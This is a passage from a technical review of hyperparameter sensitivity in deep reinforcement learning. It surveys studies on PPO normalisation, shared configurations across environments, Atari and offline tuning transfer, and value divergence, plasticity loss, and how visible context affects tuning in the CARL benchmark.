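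The experiment used five robots from the Brax simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d. Adkins and colleagues tried five values each of GAE lambda, the entropy coefficient, the policy network's learning rate and the value network's learning rate, which makes 625 configurations. They ran each configuration 200 times per robot and variant, for more than 4.3 million runs in all.

| Variant | What it does | Tuned score | Sensitivity |
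|---|---|---|---|
| Per-minibatch advantage normalisation | Subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation | Higher | Higher, by a smaller amount |
| Advantage percentile scaling | Divides advantages by the gap between running 5th and 95th percentiles of estimated returns | Higher | Higher, by a larger amount |
| Lower-bounded percentile scaling | Does the same but stops the divisor from becoming very small | Higher | Higher, by a larger amount |
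| Value-target symlog | Compresses the value function's targets | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher |
| Observation normalisation | Subtracts a running mean from observations and divides by a running standard deviation | Little change | Perhaps slightly lower |
| Observation symlog | Compresses observations | Little change | Perhaps slightly lower |

No variant clearly improved both the tuned score and sensitivity. All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised the tuned score but also made PPO depend more on tuning for each robot. With the two percentile methods, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score, so the best fixed configuration did worse than plain PPO's. These results are some evidence against the idea that normalisation works by making algorithms easier to tune.

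Percentile scaling may have made the entropy coefficient easier to choose, as its designers wanted, but the learning rates harder to choose. Adkins and colleagues list configurations for each robot, apparently the best ones. For plain PPO, the entropy coefficient ranges from 0.001 on Hopper and Swimmer to 0.1 on Walker2d, a factor of 100, while the policy's learning rate varies by a factor of 10. With percentile scaling, the entropy coefficient varies by only a factor of 10, but the policy's learning rate varies by a factor of 1,000. The dimensionality analysis is consistent with this explanation. For plain PPO, the most valuable pair to tune was GAE lambda and the entropy coefficient. For both percentile methods, it was GAE lambda and the value network's learning rate, and the entropy coefficient did not make the top three. The evidence is thin, since the extreme learning rate comes from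 Swimmer alone.

Dimensionality also distinguished the two percentile methods, which had similar scores and sensitivity. The lower-bounded version scored higher when only one or two hyperparameters were tuned. Scores levelled off after three hyperparameters for some variants and kept rising almost linearly up to all four for others.

Adkins and colleagues state that both measures depend on the environments, how finely the sweep divides each range and the normalisation method. When they dropped one robot at a time, most variants stayed in the same position relative to plain PPO. They also note that the five robots may not differ enough in reward size for value-target symlog to show a benefit. Symlog did worst on Ant, where the listed average return fell from 39 to 9, and did slightly better than plain PPO on Hopper.

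Two further choices matter to anyone reusing the numbers. The grid spans five orders of magnitude for the entropy coefficient and for each learning rate, with one value per order, so the best setting for a robot may lie between grid points. Adkins and colleagues also discarded configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged the rest over only the runs that did not diverge, so diverging in 5% of runs does not lower a configuration's score.

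Better performance does not always come with more sensitivity. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, applied the measure to SAC and six variants of its critic, with about 27,000 runs on fourteen tasks. A critic that learned from several consecutive replayed steps at a time, instead of one, reached a higher peak score than standard SAC at roughly the same sensitivity. They drew configurations at random from around one they had tuned for standard SAC, which if anything should have favoured the standard version. Replay also raised the peak score of a variant that uses generalised advantage estimation, but its sensitivity rose too.

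### One configuration for six small tasks

The right-hand term of the sensitivity formula is informative by itself because it measures how well an algorithm performs when its user must choose one configuration for all environments. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) uses this score as a benchmark. The experimenter runs every configuration a few times in every environment, normalises the scores, picks the configuration with the highest average and reruns it with many more seeds. Patterson and colleagues normalise by rank, scoring each run by the share of all runs in that environment that did worse, so their numbers are not comparable with those of Adkins and colleagues.

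Patterson and colleagues tested four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs of every configuration. Two were deep RL algorithms, DQN and a version called DeepQ that differs only in its loss function. The other two, Q-learning and Expected Sarsa, used hand-designed features instead of neural networks. DeepQ looked reliable when it was tuned separately for each task. With one configuration shared across all six, it did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the configuration that was best overall gave up performance on those two tasks to do better on the other four.

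Across the four algorithms, using the shared configuration lowered scores by up to almost 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale in some simulated experiments. Scores fell more for the two algorithms without neural networks than for the deep ones. This does not show that those two are harder to tune, because Patterson and colleagues tried 72 configurations of each, against 48 for the deep algorithms, and a larger set gives more opportunity to tailor the choice to each task. A fair comparison of sensitivity needs search spaces of similar size and width.

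Many researchers try to save computation by tuning on a few environments and then testing on the full set. On Atari, for example, a long-standing suggestion is to tune on five of the 57 games. Patterson and colleagues simulated this practice by resampling their data 10,000 times, each time choosing configurations on two random tasks out of six. Even with 100 runs per configuration, the ranking of the four algorithms was very unstable, and with three runs it was correct only about 40% of the time. Choosing on all six tasks gave the correct overall ranking every time, even with just three runs per configuration.

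They also ran DDPG on 28 continuous-control tasks and concluded that none of their five algorithms did well under a shared configuration. DeepQ's outright failures support this conclusion more strongly than the averages do, because rank-based scores only compare agents within the pool.

### Atari: changing the game, the agent or the amount of data

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, compared three kinds of transfer. They trained DER and DrQ(ε), two relatives of DQN, on 26 Atari games and varied 12 hyperparameters, for a total of about 108,000 runs. Training lasted either 100,000 agent steps (under two hours of play) or 100 times as long.

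The history of DER shows why the length of training matters. An algorithm called SimPLe had beaten Rainbow when training was short. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for short training without changing the algorithm. The retuned version, named DER, beat SimPLe.

To measure consistency, Obando-Ceron and colleagues rank the values of one hyperparameter in each setting and check how far the ranks move. If V is the set of values and r_k(v) is the rank of value v in setting k, the score is

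$$\mathrm{THC} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \frac{\max_k r_k(v) - \min_k r_k(v)}{|V| - 1}$$

A score of 0 means the ranking never changes, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs retuning. Values with overlapping confidence intervals get averaged ranks, so small random differences count for less. In one of the paper's examples, a hyperparameter has three values, and the value that is best in three of five games comes last in another. The ranks of the three values move by 2, 1 and 2 places, which gives a score of (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83. If two values keep swapping first and second place while the third is always last, the score is 0.33.

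Good hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short to long training. One of the narrowest settings for DER's convolutional layers was the worst choice for short training and the best for long training. Good values carried over least between games. With long training, a batch size of 4 was the best choice for DrQ(ε) on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and the worst on nearly all the other games. A discount factor of 0.99 was best for DER on 12 games and worst on Private Eye.

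The contrast between games and agents is partly due to the formula. The range between a value's best and worst rank can grow but not shrink as more settings are compared, and there were 26 games but only two agents and two training lengths. The reversals in individual games are better evidence. The measure also doesn't account for how much the score changes when a value's rank changes.

Tuning a hyperparameter for a single game can sometimes change an agent's return a great deal. On Gopher, DER's return rose about 28-fold when Obando-Ceron and colleagues changed the update horizon, the number of steps of actual reward in each training target, from its default of 10 to 1. But the default came from short training, and this run was long. A horizon of 1 was also the best choice for DER across all the games with long training, so the gain combines the effects of the game and the training length.

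### JumpStart: 114 offline datasets

In JumpStart, the largest study of transfer, Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms, trying up to 200 configurations for each pair of algorithm and dataset.

Omi and colleagues compared their tuned agents with the original implementations on 49 datasets, running the originals with the inventors' recommended settings or the closest available ones. With those settings, BCQ, which keeps the agent close to actions found in the data, outperformed IQL, which learns values without evaluating actions outside the data. Tuning reversed this order. In continuous control, 25 to 50 configurations were enough to get most of the improvement in score, but the ranking of the algorithms took more configurations to stabilize. A tuning budget large enough to build a good agent may therefore be too small to determine which algorithm is best.

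For most algorithms, one to three hyperparameters account for much of the measured effect. For ReBRAC, an offline actor-critic method, the top three of nine hyperparameters had a median share of 86%, compared with 33% if all nine had mattered equally. The most important hyperparameters are not always the ones people usually tune. In continuous control, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ, and the number of hidden units mattered most for Decision Transformer, which treats control as sequence prediction. For ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of actions executed before replanning mattered more on several datasets.

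Omi and colleagues measured a hyperparameter's importance by the rank correlation between its value and the score. This method detects steady upward or downward trends, but it can miss a hyperparameter whose best value is in the middle of the range, since scores that rise and then fall may have a correlation near zero. The true list of important hyperparameters could therefore be somewhat longer.

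Omi and colleagues also tested directly whether configurations transfer to new tasks. For six of the algorithms, they pooled the best 10% of configurations from each training environment and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. They then tried these defaults on 25 environments that had not been used to choose them. They summarized the results with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of results, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 matches the agent that generated the data.

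| Configuration | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| Existing library defaults | 0.47 |
| Defaults derived from other environments | 0.70 |
| Tuned on the target environment | 0.93 |

The derived defaults recovered half the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new environment. They worked because good values often fell in broad regions that overlapped between environments. Depending on the algorithm, the derived value for a single hyperparameter landed in the target environment's good region 61–83% of the time. Library defaults did so 33–63% of the time, no better than values drawn at random from the search range (52–63%).

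Some of the 25 environments may have been similar to those used to set the defaults, for example two mazes from the same collection, and the defaults could transfer less well to a new kind of task. The result also leaves the question open for online RL.

### How the choice of environments shapes the result

These studies agree that the best configuration changes between environments and that tuning for each one often brings a large gain. A shared configuration can still be decent in every environment without being the best in any, like configuration 3 in the example with A and B, so the studies may disagree less than they seem to about how bad sharing is. Obando-Ceron and colleagues think no single configuration will ever perform strongly in every environment, while Omi and colleagues found defaults that transfer fairly well. Those defaults beat the library's but still fell 0.23 short of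 full tuning, and Omi and colleagues recommend them as a starting point, not as a replacement for tuning.

The measured shortfall depends heavily on which environments are included. Suppose we add a third environment, C, to the example, and all three configurations score 1.0 on it. The tuned average becomes 0.97 and the best fixed average 0.80, so sensitivity falls from 0.25 to 0.17, although the algorithm has not changed. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look robust in this way, though normalising the scores partly counteracts this. Easy environments like C do exist. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that results on InvertedPendulum were stable over most hyperparameter ranges, while those on HalfCheetah varied widely.

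This can happen without anyone cheating. Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car are a popular set of test problems, and Patterson and colleagues point out that an experimenter who used only those three might conclude that one learning rate suits DQN on every task. Adding Puddle World reverses the conclusion, because hardly any learning rate is good on both Puddle World and Cartpole. No learning rate worked well for DQN on more than half of their six tasks.

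Comparisons between algorithms are just as sensitive to the choice of tasks. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that DQN and Rainbow can swap ranks depending on which Atari games are averaged. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their continuous-control datasets. The top algorithm differed from that of the full collection in about 25% of the 10-dataset subsets and about 15% of the 20-dataset subsets. They also searched for subsets that favored particular algorithms, and found some with 10 to 12 datasets, a normal size for a published benchmark, in which ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ clearly ranked first.

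An environment's name does not fully specify the task. In Atari games with several lives, an experimenter can end the training episode when the agent loses one life or only when the game is over. Castro found that this choice can strongly affect DQN's score. Ending the episode when a life is lost is off by default in two popular software libraries and on in two others, so two groups who tune DQN on the same game with default options may be tuning it for different tasks.

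## Theory and mechanism experiments on why hyperparameters matter

To explain why a learning rate suits one task and ruins another, researchers have to show how it affects the score, step by step. The best way to test such an explanation is to block one step and leave the others intact. Researchers have done this for several proposed causes, and the evidence is strongest for runaway value estimates, which depend on hyperparameters such as the replay ratio and the number of reward steps in each training target. The evidence is weaker for the popular idea that bad hyperparameters lead to bad data, which then makes training worse.

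### The agent's own data

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the quality of an RL agent's training data depends on what the agent has already learned, so a learning rate that is slightly too high could cause bad updates that produce bad data, which then causes more bad updates. In supervised learning, a bad update doesn't change the dataset, and later updates could repair the damage. A small change in a hyperparameter might therefore have a much larger effect in RL.

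Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this loop to study its effect. They trained Double DQN agents in pairs on Atari games. The active agent collected data by playing as usual. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order, but played only during evaluation. Both agents had the same architecture and hyperparameters but different initial weights.

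The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for its partner. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games. This is probably because the active agent rarely takes actions it considers bad, so if the passive agent overrates one of those actions, the data contain little to correct it. An agent that plays for itself would try the action, get a lower reward than expected and reduce its estimate. Consistent with this explanation, the gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

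The feedback loop therefore corrects errors as well as compounding them, and these experiments provide stronger evidence for the correction. They also support an account of how one hyperparameter, the exploration rate, affects performance. Raising it in the active agent put more of the neglected actions into the data, and the passive agent's score rose relative to the active agent's. The downward spiral is also plausible for the learning rate, but these experiments did not test it because both agents always used the same learning rate. A direct test would run the same learning-rate sweep on agents that collect their own data and on agents that learn from another agent's data.

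### Bootstrapping in a two-state example

Many RL algorithms use bootstrapping, which means they train a value function on targets that include its own estimates. The target for a state is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so it changes when that estimate changes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says such methods can diverge because they typically do not minimise a fixed objective.

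van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the danger with a classic example. There are two states, and state 1 leads to state 2. The value function has a single weight w and multiplies it by a feature, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. The estimates are therefore w and 2w. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. Now update only state 1, with learning rate α:

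$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

If γ is above 1/2, the target 2γw is further from zero than the current estimate w. Each update moves w towards the target but also moves the estimate for state 2 by twice as much, so the target moves further away. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, and after 100 updates it has grown about 11,500-fold. With γ = 0.4, the factor is 0.98, and after 100 updates the weight has shrunk to about 0.13 of its starting value.

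Here the discount factor determines whether the weight diverges, and the learning rate affects only how fast. At γ = 0.99, cutting α to 0.01 reduces the growth over 100 updates to a factor of 2.7, but over 1,000 updates the weight still grows by a factor of about 17,000. An experimenter who ran a short sweep might think the lower learning rate had solved the problem.

Updating only state 1 is an extreme case of off-policy learning, in which the training data do not match what the current policy would experience. If the agent updated each state as often as it visited it, state 2 would get several updates for each update of state 1. Those updates would shrink the weight, and it would converge to zero. The "deadly triad" is the combination of off-policy learning, bootstrapping and function approximation (estimating values with a formula or network that generalises between states).

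The example proves that divergence is possible, but it does not show how often deep networks diverge. With one weight, the function cannot change its estimate for state 1 without also changing its estimate for state 2. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a single learnable parameter u, making the estimate w(φ + u), where φ is the feature. The values grew at first but then returned to zero. A deep network is far more flexible. The example also has no actions, so it cannot show whether inflated values hurt the policy. An agent acts just as well if its estimates are all too high but still rank the actions correctly.

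The same reasoning extends to deep networks approximately. For a small learning rate, an update in one situation y changes the estimate in another situation x by about

$$\Delta Q(x) \approx \alpha\,\delta(y)\,\nabla Q(x)\cdot\nabla Q(y)$$

where δ(y) is the gap between target and estimate, and the gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights. In the two-state example, the product of the gradients is 1 × 2 = 2, which is why state 2 moves twice as far as state 1. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used a linear approximation of this type to study when an update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. From the analysis, they built an algorithm that learned stably on simulated robots without target networks or several other customary safeguards. That is some evidence that the approximation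 captures what goes wrong in real networks.

### How often deep networks diverge

Van Hasselt and colleagues then measured divergence directly by training 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. They called any larger estimate soft divergence.

No run diverged without limit. Estimates often passed a million but then usually fell back below 100, much like the two-state example with the extra parameter. Soft divergence was still common, and how often it occurred depended heavily on the algorithm's design.

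| Change | Update rule | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 steps of real reward in each target | Q-learning | 94% → 21% |
| From uniform replay to strongly favouring surprising transitions | Q-learning | 52% → 77% |
| Same change in replay | Double Q-learning | 2% → 23% |
| From small to larger networks | Q-learning | 53% → 67% |

Plain Q-learning, without a target network, had soft divergence in 61% of runs across all its settings, compared with about 10% for double Q-learning with a target network. Larger networks diverged more often, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to diverge less because they could better distinguish between states. The larger networks still scored higher.

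The experiment tried every combination of these settings, so it is good evidence that they affect divergence. The evidence that divergence leads to poor scores is only correlational. Runs with unrealistic value estimates tended to score badly, but some Q-learning runs with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well.

Ostrovski and colleagues' paired-agent experiments also suggest that bootstrapping amplifies errors more than it causes them. When the passive agent computed its targets from its partner's estimates, it no longer overestimated values relative to its partner, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games.

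### Replay ratio and value divergence

The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. Standard SAC often learns worse at high ratios, even though more updates should extract more learning from the same experience. An influential explanation from 2022, called primacy bias, is that the agent overfits its earliest experience and can't recover. The usual remedy is to periodically reset the networks to random weights and retrain them from the replay buffer.

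*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) found a different cause, exploding value estimates. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues collected 1,000 random transitions on a task where a robot finger spins an object, trained SAC on them for 25,000 to 100,000 updates, and then continued normal training. The critic's estimates exploded even on those 1,000 transitions, and more updates made them worse. Overfitting does not explain this, because an overfitted critic would be accurate on the data it had seen. Agents could often still learn afterwards, but they first had to unlearn the inflated values.

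Hussing and colleagues suspected that the critic overrated actions missing from the data, that these estimates entered the targets, and that the optimiser's momentum sped up the growth. To test the first step, they forced the policy to stay close to the recorded actions. Divergence became much smaller but did not disappear. Then they changed the critic so that it rescaled its last layer of features to length 1:

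$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

The size of the value estimates now depended mainly on the final layer, whose input features could not grow large. Divergence stopped completely, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed.

The fix also worked in ordinary training. On 15 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each, SAC with the normalised critic and a replay ratio of 8 matched the average score of SAC with resets and a ratio of 32. On much harder tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than a random policy because the agent never learned anything useful between resets, while SAC with the normalised critic did well even at a ratio of 1.

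This is among the best evidence for any of the proposed causes, because Hussing and colleagues traced how a higher replay ratio inflates the values and then blocked that effect. Divergence was not the only problem, since performance still fell slightly when the ratio rose from 8 to 32, and resetting the actor recovered much of the loss. They also did not vary the other hyperparameters, so the results do not show whether a normalised critic makes the learning rate, for example, easier to choose.

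### Reward scale, learning rate and entropy

Rescaling the rewards of a task can change the best values of two hyperparameters at once. Consider a policy update with learning rate η and entropy coefficient β, and multiply all rewards by c. Once the value function has adjusted, the advantages are also c times as large:

$$\eta\,\nabla\big[c\hat{A}\log\pi + \beta H\big] = (\eta c)\,\nabla\Big[\hat{A}\log\pi + \frac{\beta}{c}\,H\Big]$$

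Here H is the policy's entropy. Multiplying rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten and dividing the entropy coefficient by ten. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the change in the learning rate. It does not cancel the change in the entropy coefficient, because that changes the balance between the reward and entropy terms.

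The algebra is certain, but it is unclear how much of the sensitivity measured in sweeps comes from reward scale. The closest thing to a test is the PPO experiment by Adkins and colleagues, in which normalising the advantages raised sensitivity. Reward scale therefore cannot be the main cause, at least on the five robots in that experiment.

Scale matters more when it enters through an exponential. Töpperwien and colleagues trained policies by imitating recorded actions, giving each action the weight

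$$w = \min\{e^{\alpha A},\ w_{\max}\}$$

where A is the action's estimated advantage and α is now a temperature, not a learning rate. Suppose two actions have advantages of 0 and 2. With α = 1, the better action gets about 7 times the weight of the other. If the same task had advantages ten times as large, the ratio would be almost 500 million without the cap. The policy would then imitate a handful of actions and ignore the rest. Dividing α by ten restores the original weights exactly, so a good temperature for one advantage scale can be useless for another.

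### Three effects of the discount factor

The discount factor is hard to set partly because it affects learning in at least three ways. For example, it determines the agent's horizon, so at γ = 0.9 the agent has almost no incentive to walk 100 steps to a goal.

It also affects noise. If every reward has independent random noise with variance s², the variance of the discounted return over a long episode is

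$$s^2(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{s^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is about 5s² at γ = 0.9, 50s² at 0.99 and 500s² at 0.999. A higher γ therefore makes the returns harder to learn from. It also gives bootstrapped estimates more weight in the targets, so errors die out more slowly or grow, as in the two-state example.

A low discount factor is more stable but may make the agent solve the wrong problem. The best compromise depends on how long the task takes and how noisy its rewards are, so there is little reason to expect one value to suit every task. Each effect is well established mathematically, but a sweep over γ changes all three together and cannot show which one changed the score. Van Hasselt and colleagues separated the effect of bootstrapping from that of the horizon by keeping γ at 0.99 and varying the number of real reward steps in the targets.

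### Why the best values move during training

Mohan and colleagues found that the best learning rates and discount factors shifted between phases of training, perhaps because the agent's situation changes as it improves. On CartPole, an untrained agent drops the pole after a few dozen steps, so it hardly matters whether it looks 50 or 500 steps ahead. The difference matters more once the agent can keep the pole up for hundreds of steps. This could explain why the discount factor mattered most for DQN in the last phase, although they did not test this explanation.

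Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more specific mechanism in PPO. For continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action a from a bell curve. A network outputs its mean μ, and its standard deviation σ sets how much the agent explores. As training goes on, σ tends to shrink. The gradient for the network's weights θ is

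$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu$$

The difference a − μ is typically about as large as σ, so the gradient grows roughly as 1/σ. Grieco and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the sharpness of the loss grows at least as fast as 1/σ². Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, and plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the largest safe learning rate may fall a hundredfold. Since a higher entropy coefficient keeps σ from shrinking, the best learning rate depends on both the entropy coefficient and the stage of training.

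To check the theory, they trained a simulated robot arm with 30 seeds and reset σ to its starting value every 500 iterations. Gradient size and sharpness changed with σ at about the predicted rates. They then ran experiments on Slippery Ant, a four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changes every two million steps. Standard PPO eventually collapses on this task. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but rewards stalled slightly above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000.

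Grieco and colleagues also recorded how σ changed under a successful remedy, which combined a retuned optimiser with a penalty on large weights. They then imposed the same σ schedule on standard PPO, without the retuning or the penalty. Over 100 seeds, this performed about as well as the full remedy, so keeping σ from collapsing was enough on this task. But σ also determines which actions the agent tries, so the gain may come from better data as much as from smaller gradients. The result with the lower learning rate also suggests this, because it addressed the step size but still left half the reward missing.

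*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) adjusts PPO's batch size during training according to how fast the policy is changing. On ten Atari games, the best range of batch sizes was 2,048 to 8,192 samples. The rule itself still needs tuning, as it has five values to choose: the smallest and largest batch, two thresholds for policy change and the interval between adjustments. The thresholds with the best average score hurt performance on one game, BattleZone, so the default uses a different pair.

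### Plasticity loss

Plasticity, a network's ability to learn something new, often declines over a long training run. The network may then be unable to use good data when it gets them, which would make early hyperparameter choices hard to undo. OPEN, a learned optimiser, is designed to address plasticity loss, among other problems.

Researchers have not settled on a cause. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists units that stop responding to any input, growing weights, and features that become redundant, and notes that these do not always occur together. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes part of the problem to gradients that become too small, while Grieco and colleagues blame gradients that become too large. Both could be right, since the first explanation concerns deep RL in general and the second concerns PPO with a shrinking σ. However,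 a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether plasticity matters more when the environment is noisy. Noise should harm a network more if it stays fitted to early experience, because it cannot average the noise out over the whole run. They trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated robots, adding random noise to the observations or actions. They compared standard SAC with versions that added resets every 200,000 steps, layer normalisation (which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale), or both. They ran each version with five seeds at replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8.

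They measured plasticity by giving a copy of the critic a small new task, to fit its own current outputs plus random offsets. If L is the error before some extra training and L′ the error afterwards, plasticity is

$$P = \frac{L - L'}{L}$$

A score of 1 means that the network learned the new task perfectly, and 0 that it learned nothing.

Averaged over the three robots, resets beat standard SAC at every noise level, and their advantage grew with observation noise, as predicted, but not with action noise. On the four-legged robot, most runs that failed to beat a random policy had lost nearly all their plasticity. On the easiest task, a two-legged walker, noise was instead associated with higher plasticity, and higher plasticity with slightly lower scores.

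Resets don't cleanly test the plasticity explanation, because they erase inflated value estimates along with weights that have lost their ability to learn. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore also tracked the critic's largest estimates. With strong observation noise, standard SAC's estimates diverged on the four-legged robot but not on the humanoid, where all four methods ended up with similar scores. Bordne and Biedenkapp concluded that for SAC in noisy environments, stable value estimates matter more than avoiding overfitting to early data. This agrees with Hussing and colleagues, who had found the same divergence without noise.

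Higher replay ratios did not generally make SAC more vulnerable to noise, contrary to what the overfitting explanation would suggest. Combining resets with layer normalisation worked worse than resets alone at all three levels of observation noise, but better under action noise. Remedies that help individually may therefore still need to be tested together on the target task.

Plasticity loss is well documented in tasks that keep changing, like Slippery Ant. The evidence that it explains ordinary hyperparameter sensitivity is weaker, since most of it consists of correlations between plasticity and score.

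### What remains when the data are fixed

Offline learning removes the feedback loop, because a bad learning rate cannot spoil a fixed dataset. The large offline sweeps by Omi and colleagues show that offline algorithms are still not easy to tune, so the loop is neither the main source of sensitivity nor required for it. The loop may still add to the problem in online learning.

Offline training still relies on bootstrapping, which still depends on the discount factor. When Hussing and colleagues trained SAC on 1,000 fixed transitions, in effect a short offline run, the values diverged without any new data. Offline agents also can't correct an overrated action by trying it. Ostrovski and colleagues showed how much this matters by copying a trained Atari agent, freezing the original and training the copy on the original's play. The copy started with good weights and data from its own policy,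 yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when they replaced bootstrapped targets with the returns the frozen agent had obtained.

This makes the amount of training a risky hyperparameter. In the paired experiments, giving the passive agent more updates on the same data lowered its score. The gap between the passive and active agents on CartPole also depended on network shape, shrinking with wider networks and growing with deeper ones.

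The best hyperparameter values can also shift during training on a fixed dataset. Töpperwien and colleagues mapped performance across learning rates and temperatures in four phases of offline training on a maze task. For GCIQL, which learns action values for reaching goals, the best region was narrow and shifted from phase to phase. New data cannot explain this shift, but the network's estimates were still changing, which changed the advantages that the temperature multiplies.

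Accurate values would not remove the need for tuning either, because the agent still has to turn them into a policy. On a task with several objects to manipulate, a method called QRL was better than GCIQL at distinguishing random goals from those the recorded behaviour later reached. Yet its best configuration succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 87% for GCIQL. On the maze, 59% of QRL's configurations came close to its best score when it learned its policy by weighted imitation. The share fell to 2% when it derived the policy in a different way that also required learning a model of the environment.

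## Experiments with varying contexts

The experiments described so far mostly trained each agent in an environment whose rules stayed the same, but outside the laboratory, conditions such as floor friction and load weight vary. No published study seems to have measured whether this variation makes agents more sensitive to their hyperparameters. Several researchers have suggested that training an agent to cope with varying conditions also makes it harder to tune. This is plausible, but the experiments behind this suggestion compared agents that could observe the context with agents that could not, rather than comparing varying contexts with a fixed one.

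### The CARL benchmark

Most of these experiments use the CARL library. Benjamins and colleagues describe it as covering small physics problems such as Pendulum, Acrobot and LunarLander (in which the agent lands a spacecraft), as well as simulated robots, Super Mario levels and an RNA design task. Together, these tasks have 145 context features, which are quantities that can vary, such as gravity or the mass of a robot's torso. Of these features, 99% affect how the environment responds to actions, and only 4% directly affect the reward.

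Experimenters choose the range of each feature. *CARL* contrasts this with ProcGen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, where experimenters have much less control over how the levels differ. A test of amplification needs this control because it has to widen the variation while keeping everything else the same.

### Seeing the context does not always help

The simplest way to make context visible is to append its values to the agent's observation. Benjamins and colleagues tried this on several tasks, with mixed results.

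One experiment varied the viscosity of the medium around a simulated two-legged walker from 1 to 2.5 times its default. Agents that saw the context learned faster and more reliably and finished with higher scores. They did best when they saw only the feature that varied, not the full list of context features. This comparison used five seeds. The default viscosity rounds to 0.00 in the published list of features, so it is hard to tell how much the task changed.

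On Pendulum, with 20 seeds and rods of 1 to 2.2 times the normal length, showing agents the context made no meaningful difference to their average score. With some seeds, agents that saw every context feature never learned a useful policy. On Super Mario, agents with and without context did about equally well on the 16 training levels, but those with context did better on 16 new levels.

In CartPole experiments that varied pole length, agents with visible context coped better with long intervals between actions when those intervals also varied, but agents with hidden context did much better when gravity varied instead. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of gravity and length cancel out. This can happen in the Pendulum equation, where the pull of gravity depends on g/l, which stays the same if g and l both double.

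All these comparisons may be flawed because the paper lists only one hyperparameter configuration per environment, apparently for both hidden-context and visible-context agents. If the two kinds of agent need different hyperparameters, a visible-context agent might do badly only because its learning rate suits hidden-context agents.

### Tuning with hidden and visible context

In their 2022 study, Eimer, Benjamins and Lindauer tuned agents with hidden context and agents with visible context in separate runs. They trained DDPG on Pendulum and PPO on Acrobot and LunarLander, using 100 contexts with a spread of 10%. To produce hyperparameter schedules for each kind of agent, they used PB2, a form of population-based training in which a statistical model proposes new values.

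The best agents scored higher when they could see the context. On Pendulum, the best score was −262 with visible context and −312 with hidden context (closer to zero is better). On Acrobot, the scores were −80.13 and −184.65. An Acrobot agent loses one point for each step it takes to swing the free end of the arm up to a target height, so the agent with visible context needed about 80 steps and the one with hidden context about 185.

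However, more schedules and more seeds failed with visible context, and tuning with visible context failed on LunarLander. Eimer and colleagues concluded that the right hyperparameters depend on the task and on how well the agent's observations describe the environment's dynamics, and that good hyperparameters are not equally easy to find in the two settings.

Benjamins and colleagues report a similar experiment in an appendix to *Contextualize Me*. They used PB2 to tune the learning rate, discount factor and target-network update interval of DQN and DDPG on the same three environments, again with narrow variation in context. Learning speed, stability and final results differed between schedules, and PB2 found good schedules more often and more reliably when the context was hidden. All three researchers who wrote the 2022 study also worked on *Contextualize Me*, so this is not an independent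 replication.

### Why visible context might be harder to tune

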